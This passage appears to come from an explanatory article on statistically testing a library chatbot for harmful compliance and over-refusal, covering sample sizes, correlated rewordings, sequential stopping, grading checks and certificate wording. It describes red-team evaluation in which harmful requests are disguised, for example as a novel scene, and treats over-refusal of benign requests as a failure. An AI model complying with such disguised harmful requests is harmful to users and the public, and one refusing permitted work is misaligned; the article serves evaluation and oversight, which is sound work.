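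The claim covers single attempts, with no follow-up messages. Each harmful request comes in five wordings, one plain and four disguised in common ways, such as a scene in a novel. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, includes the number of attempts and the stopping rule among the minimum details of a test, because they determine whether a rate means success per attempt or success over many attempts. To support a claim about someone who keeps trying, the test would have to count each whole attack as one trial.

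Finally, the claim covers the version, system prompt and filters in use on the day of the test, and it lasts three months.

The trial can also help estimate what the harmful bank lacks. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, published a way to estimate the chance that the next item will be of a new type. The estimate is the share of items so far whose type has occurred only once. If the trial produced 200 harmful requests and three of them were the only ones of their type, about 1.5 percent of future harmful requests will be of types not yet seen. That share is larger than a 1 percent limit on all failures, so the libraries can make a claim about their bank but not about everything members might ask.

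*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to failures. It derives an upper bound on the probability that the next response fails in a new way. The bound stays valid however often the developer checks it, so in the exploratory testing before a formal test, the developer can keep exploring until the bound is low enough.

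### Limits and risks

For each half of the test, the libraries choose an unacceptable rate and a good rate:

| | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable rate | 1% | 5% |
| Good rate | 0.2% | 2% |
| Unacceptable model passes | at most 5% of the time | at most 5% of the time |
| Good model passes | at least 90% of the time | at least 90% of the time |

These risks reverse the usual practice in factories, because the libraries would rather reject a good chatbot than accept a bad one. ISO's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* (2006) gives 10 percent as the usual consumer's risk and 5 percent as the usual producer's risk.

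NIST points out that the two conditions cannot be solved directly, so the tester has to search. For each acceptance number, starting from zero, the tester finds the smallest sample that an unacceptable model passes at most 5 percent of the time, then checks how often a good model passes it. The search ends at the first acceptance number that meets both conditions. In a spreadsheet, BINOM.DIST(c, n, p, TRUE) returns the probability of passing.

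For harmful compliance, allowing two failures in 628 prompts is too strict, because a good model passes only 87 percent of the time. Allowing three failures requires at least 773 prompts. Rounding this up to 775 for the libraries gives a test that an unacceptable model passes 4.9 percent of the time and a good one passes 92.8 percent of the time.

The search for over-refusal ends like this:

| Refusals allowed | Fewest prompts | Passes if true rate is 2% |
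|---|---|---|
| 8 | 286 | 87.7% |
| 9 | 311 | 90.2% |
| 10 | 336 | 92.2% |

The smallest plan is therefore 311 prompts with nine refusals allowed, but it only just qualifies. The libraries choose 340 prompts with ten refusals allowed. An unacceptable model passes this test 4.5 percent of the time, and a good one 91.7 percent. The few extra prompts in each half let the libraries remove a mislabelled one before the test without exceeding the 5 percent risk.

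A model that is good on both measures passes the whole test about 85 percent of the time (0.928 × 0.917). A middling model, with a harmful compliance rate of 0.5 percent and an over-refusal rate of 3 percent, passes only about a quarter of the time, even though it is within both limits.

The good rate is a matter of judgment, and it has a large effect on the number of prompts needed. If the libraries wanted a model at 0.5 percent, instead of 0.2 percent, to pass the harmful half 90 percent of the time, they would need about 2,550 prompts with 17 failures allowed. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), on driver-assistance systems, criticises an earlier proposal because its choice of the second rate was arbitrary but had a large effect on the amount of testing.

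The consumer's risk should depend on how serious a wrong decision would be. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the rule that if accepting a bad model is *L* times as serious as rejecting a good one, the tester should accept only if the odds that the model is bad are at most 1 to *L*. A pass on the harmful half is about 19 times as likely for a model at 0.2 percent as for one at 1 percent. If the libraries thought beforehand that the two were equally likely, the plan is strict enough for an *L* of up to 19. Reducing the consumer's risk to 1 percent would raise that limit to about 92, but would require 1,157 prompts, with four failures allowed.

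The prior odds that a model is bad matter just as much. If nine in ten submitted models complied with 1 percent of harmful requests and the rest with 0.2 percent, about a third of the models that passed the harmful half of the test would be from the 1 percent group.

### Five wordings of one request

The figure of 775 assumes unrelated prompts. Five wordings of one request are related, because a model that falls for one is more likely to fall for the others. The usual correction is the design effect,

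$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\,r,$$

where *m* is the number of prompts in a family and *r* is the correlation between their outcomes. With five wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5, or 3. The harmful set has to triple to 2,325 prompts, in 465 families of five.

The design effect gives the size of the set but not the acceptance number. Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size, here 2,325/3, into an exact binomial calculation, because it isn't a count of independent trials. The better method is a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own failure probability, drawn from a Beta distribution with parameters

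$$\alpha = p\,\frac{1-r}{r}, \qquad \beta = (1-p)\,\frac{1-r}{r}.$$

For a failure rate of 1 percent and a correlation of 0.5, the model's two parameters are 0.01 and 0.99. With these values, 97.7 percent of families have no failures, 1 percent have one, and 0.2 percent fail in all five wordings. Summing the failures across 465 such families gives the distribution of the total.

With ten failures allowed in 2,325 prompts, an unacceptable model passes 4.7 percent of the time and a good one 92.3 percent, almost the same as with 775 unrelated prompts. Tripling the old acceptance number to nine would be slightly too strict, since a good model would pass only 89 percent of the time. Treating all 2,325 prompts as independent would be a much worse mistake, because the binomial formula would then allow 15 failures and the true consumer's risk would be 18 percent.

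The correlation is hard to measure on the model under test because a model that passes has at most ten failures, so the libraries have to estimate it beforehand from weaker models. *CogArena* (2026), which puts AI agents through psychology experiments, gives a rough idea of how high such correlations can be. The correlation between an agent's trials in one session exceeded 0.3 in 23.5 percent of the tests on proportions, and was at least 0.75 in the top tenth. If the five wordings always failed together, the libraries' plan would have a consumer's risk of 16 percent.

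With rewordings, the experts have to prepare only 465 requests instead of 775, but people have to grade three times as many responses. Where new requests are easy to prepare, it is better to use 775 of them with one randomly chosen wording each.

Whatever the design, the tester should report failures and totals in the same unit. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's Claude 2 model card, which reported that the model did worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card didn't say how many were harmful. Users receive responses, so the rate of harmful responses is what matters to them, and readers couldn't work it out from the card.

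### Claims about each kind of harm

The libraries also want to draw separate conclusions about topics such as weapons or self-harm. Each of the five groups has 93 requests. The libraries count a request as failed if any of its five wordings gets harmful help, so each request is a separate trial. If 5 percent of a group's requests would fail, the chance of at most one failure in 93 is just under 5 percent, and the chance of none is 0.85 percent.

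How many failures to allow depends on how the libraries use the results. If a model had to pass in all five groups, they could allow one failed request in each without correcting for multiple tests, just as the two halves of a paired test need no correction. They would need a correction if the certificate listed only the groups the model passed, because a model that is unacceptable in all five would have a 23 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of passing in at least one.

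*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, derives two corrections for testing several capabilities at once. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted risk by the number of groups. Each group is then allowed a 1 percent risk, so the libraries may name a group only if none of its 93 requests failed.

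The other correction, from the statistician R. J. Simes, is less strict because it uses the groups' results together. Under a procedure that Yosef Hochberg built on it in 1988, the libraries name all five groups if none has more than one failed request, and otherwise name only the groups with no failures. The chance of wrongly naming any group stays below 5 percent. With a good model, the libraries name all five groups about 70 percent of the time.

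The libraries use this rule only for the wording of the certificate. Making it a condition for passing would fail too many good models.

### Stopping early

A tester who has graded 500 responses without a failure may wonder whether to continue. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, showed how to stop early without losing control of the risks. His test keeps a running ratio of how likely the results so far would be for a good model and for an unacceptable one:

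$$R = \left(\frac{0.002}{0.01}\right)^{d}\left(\frac{0.998}{0.99}\right)^{n-d},$$

where *d* is the number of harmful responses among the *n* graded so far. Each acceptable response raises the ratio by 0.8 percent, and each harmful one divides it by five. The boundaries come from the two risks. The model passes when *R* reaches 0.90/0.05, or 18, and fails when *R* falls to 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. Between the two, the tester carries on.

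For unrelated prompts, this gives the following rules:

| Harmful responses | Passes after | Fails if they occur within the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360 prompts | – |
| 1 | 561 | – |
| 2 | 762 | 122 prompts |
| 3 | 963 | 323 |

Testing a good model takes about 530 prompts on average, almost a third fewer than the fixed plan's 775. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report savings of up to 40 percent when the capability is absent. ISO says savings can reach 85 percent for very good lots.

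The saving is only an average, and about one in nine tests of a good model would run past 775 prompts. In principle, a test could go on indefinitely, so ISO's plans cap the sample size and account for the cap when calculating the risks. ISO also forbids inspectors from switching between types of plan during an inspection, because choosing a plan based on the results changes the risks.

Wald's boundaries are approximate, and in this example the true consumer's risk is about 5.2 percent. Raising the upper boundary from 18 to 20 brings that risk below 5 percent. It also guarantees that the ratio for an unacceptable model has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching the boundary, however long the test runs and whatever the tester's reason for stopping. With the higher boundary, a flawless model passes after 373 prompts instead of 360.

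A running measure of evidence with this property is called an e-process. *CELEUS* (2026) uses e-processes to evaluate language models with fewer labels, and *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses them for audits in which the tester chooses each new case based on earlier results.

ISO recommends sequential plans only when inspecting an item is expensive compared with organising the inspection. For a chatbot, human grading costs much more than collecting responses. A tester can therefore collect all the responses at once, shuffle them and have people grade them one by one until the ratio crosses a boundary.

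When the test includes related wordings, each step has to cover a whole family of them. In the beta-binomial model, a family without failures raises the ratio by about 1.9 percent, and a family with any failures divides it by about five, however many of its wordings failed. A model with no failures passes after 158 families, or 790 responses. The libraries still keep the fixed plan, because they need all 93 requests in each group to draw any conclusion about that group.

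Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their exact tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones reporting no dangerous capability had too few trials to support the thresholds in the accompanying policy claims. Kaur's review of eight test sets shows how large the shortfall can be. AdvBench, a common set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough to support a limit of 1 percent. But a model that fails one time in a thousand would complete it with no failures 59 percent of the time, so such a result is poor evidence for a limit of 0.1 percent.

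The libraries' test can show that a chatbot meets the limit, but it usually can't show that the chatbot is better than the previous version. Kaur calculates that reliably detecting a drop from 1 to 0.5 percent takes about 3,700 prompts per version.

### Rules to fix before the first prompt

Small decisions made after the results are in can raise the risks the plan is meant to limit. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists freedom to choose the analysis after seeing the results among the main threats to a study's conclusions. If the libraries excused one failure because the response seemed borderline, they would in effect allow 11 failures, and the consumer's risk would rise from 4.7 to 6.5 percent.

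The libraries first have people grade all 2,325 responses in the harmful set. If a language model graded them instead, and people checked 300 of the responses it cleared and found none harmful, up to 1 percent of the rest could still be harmful. That is more than 20 responses, twice what the plan allows.

Human readers also miss harmful responses, so a second person rereads every response marked harmful and a random 300 of the others, and a third settles disagreements. If the second reader finds even one harmful response among the 300, someone has to reread the whole set. This check has a 94 percent chance of finding a missed response if the first reader missed 20, but only a 50 percent chance if the first reader missed five.

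The plan needs a rule for missing responses because they may not be missing at random. Harmful help tends to be longer than a refusal, so a time-out is more likely to remove a failure than a success. The libraries resend a prompt up to three times if the connection fails, keep the first complete response, and count the prompt as a failure if none arrives. They count a message that a filter has blocked the request as a refusal, not a missing response.

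The libraries also have to decide how many retests to allow, since unlimited retests would let almost any model pass eventually. They could allow two attempts with new prompts each time and make both stricter, with eight failures allowed on the harmful set and nine on the benign set. An unacceptable model would pass less than 5 percent of the time over both attempts. A good model would pass one of them about 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for the single test. This plan would work better, but it needs a second set of prompts and the libraries have only one. They therefore allow one attempt per version and will publish any failures by earlier versions.

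The certificate expires after three months, or sooner if the developer changes the model, system prompt or filters. Every month the libraries rerun the old prompts to look for unannounced changes.

### Is the precision real?

One could object that this is a lot of work for a number that only looks exact. People have to grade 2,665 responses, which takes about 89 hours at two minutes each, not counting any second reading. Experts have to write hundreds of requests that the developer has never seen. The result still depends on an assumed correlation and a bank of invented requests. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that results on a test set predict results on other questions from that set, but real tasks don't come from a test set.

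The limits, such as 1 percent on harmful compliance, aren't scientific findings either. Daley (2026) describes a similar case in *Proving the Negative*. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven, but neither number came from technical experts.

The objection is right about the bank and the limits, and no sample size can answer it. But it isn't a reason for the libraries to skip the calculation. Any rule for accepting a chatbot, even trying it for an afternoon, has a consumer's risk, whether or not anyone calculates it. The calculation also shows which assumptions matter. Getting the correlation wrong could raise the risk from 5 to 16 percent, which is a better reason to study weaker models first than a general warning about uncertainty.

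The grading time is easier to reduce, because the libraries can make a weaker claim. With 100 unrelated harmful prompts and no failures, they could claim a failure rate below 3 percent, but not below 1 percent, after about three hours of grading.

The objection holds for very rare harms. Kaur calculates that to support a limit of one failure in 10,000 prompts, a tester needs almost 30,000 independent prompts without a failure. Few testers could have people grade that many, and even that limit may be too loose for biological weapons. A decision about such harms has to draw on other evidence, such as how well the filters work and whether the model has the dangerous knowledge.

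### What the certificate may state

Suppose the chatbot gives harmful help in 6 of 2,325 responses and refuses 5 of 340 benign requests. It passes, and the libraries may write:

> With 95 percent confidence, version 4.2 of the assistant, with the system prompt and filters in use on 11 January 2027, gives harmful help in fewer than 1 percent of single attempts at requests from the libraries' harmful bank and refuses fewer than 5 percent of requests from their benign bank, as graded under the libraries' written policy.

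Below this sentence they list both counts, the number of families, the assumed correlation of 0.5, the groups they may name, any failures by earlier versions and the expiry date. The counts fit on one line, but developers often leave them out. In nine public documents on leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both an exact number of failures and an exact total.

The libraries may not write:

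> The assistant refuses 99 percent of harmful requests.

A safe answer counts as a success on the harmful set, just as a refusal does, so the test didn't measure refusals there. The sentence also extends the result from one bank to all harmful requests, and from single attempts to whole requests. The difference between attempts and requests matters even for a user who tries only the five wordings in the test. At a failure rate of 1 percent per attempt and a correlation of 0.5, at least one wording gets harmful help for 2.3 percent of requests.
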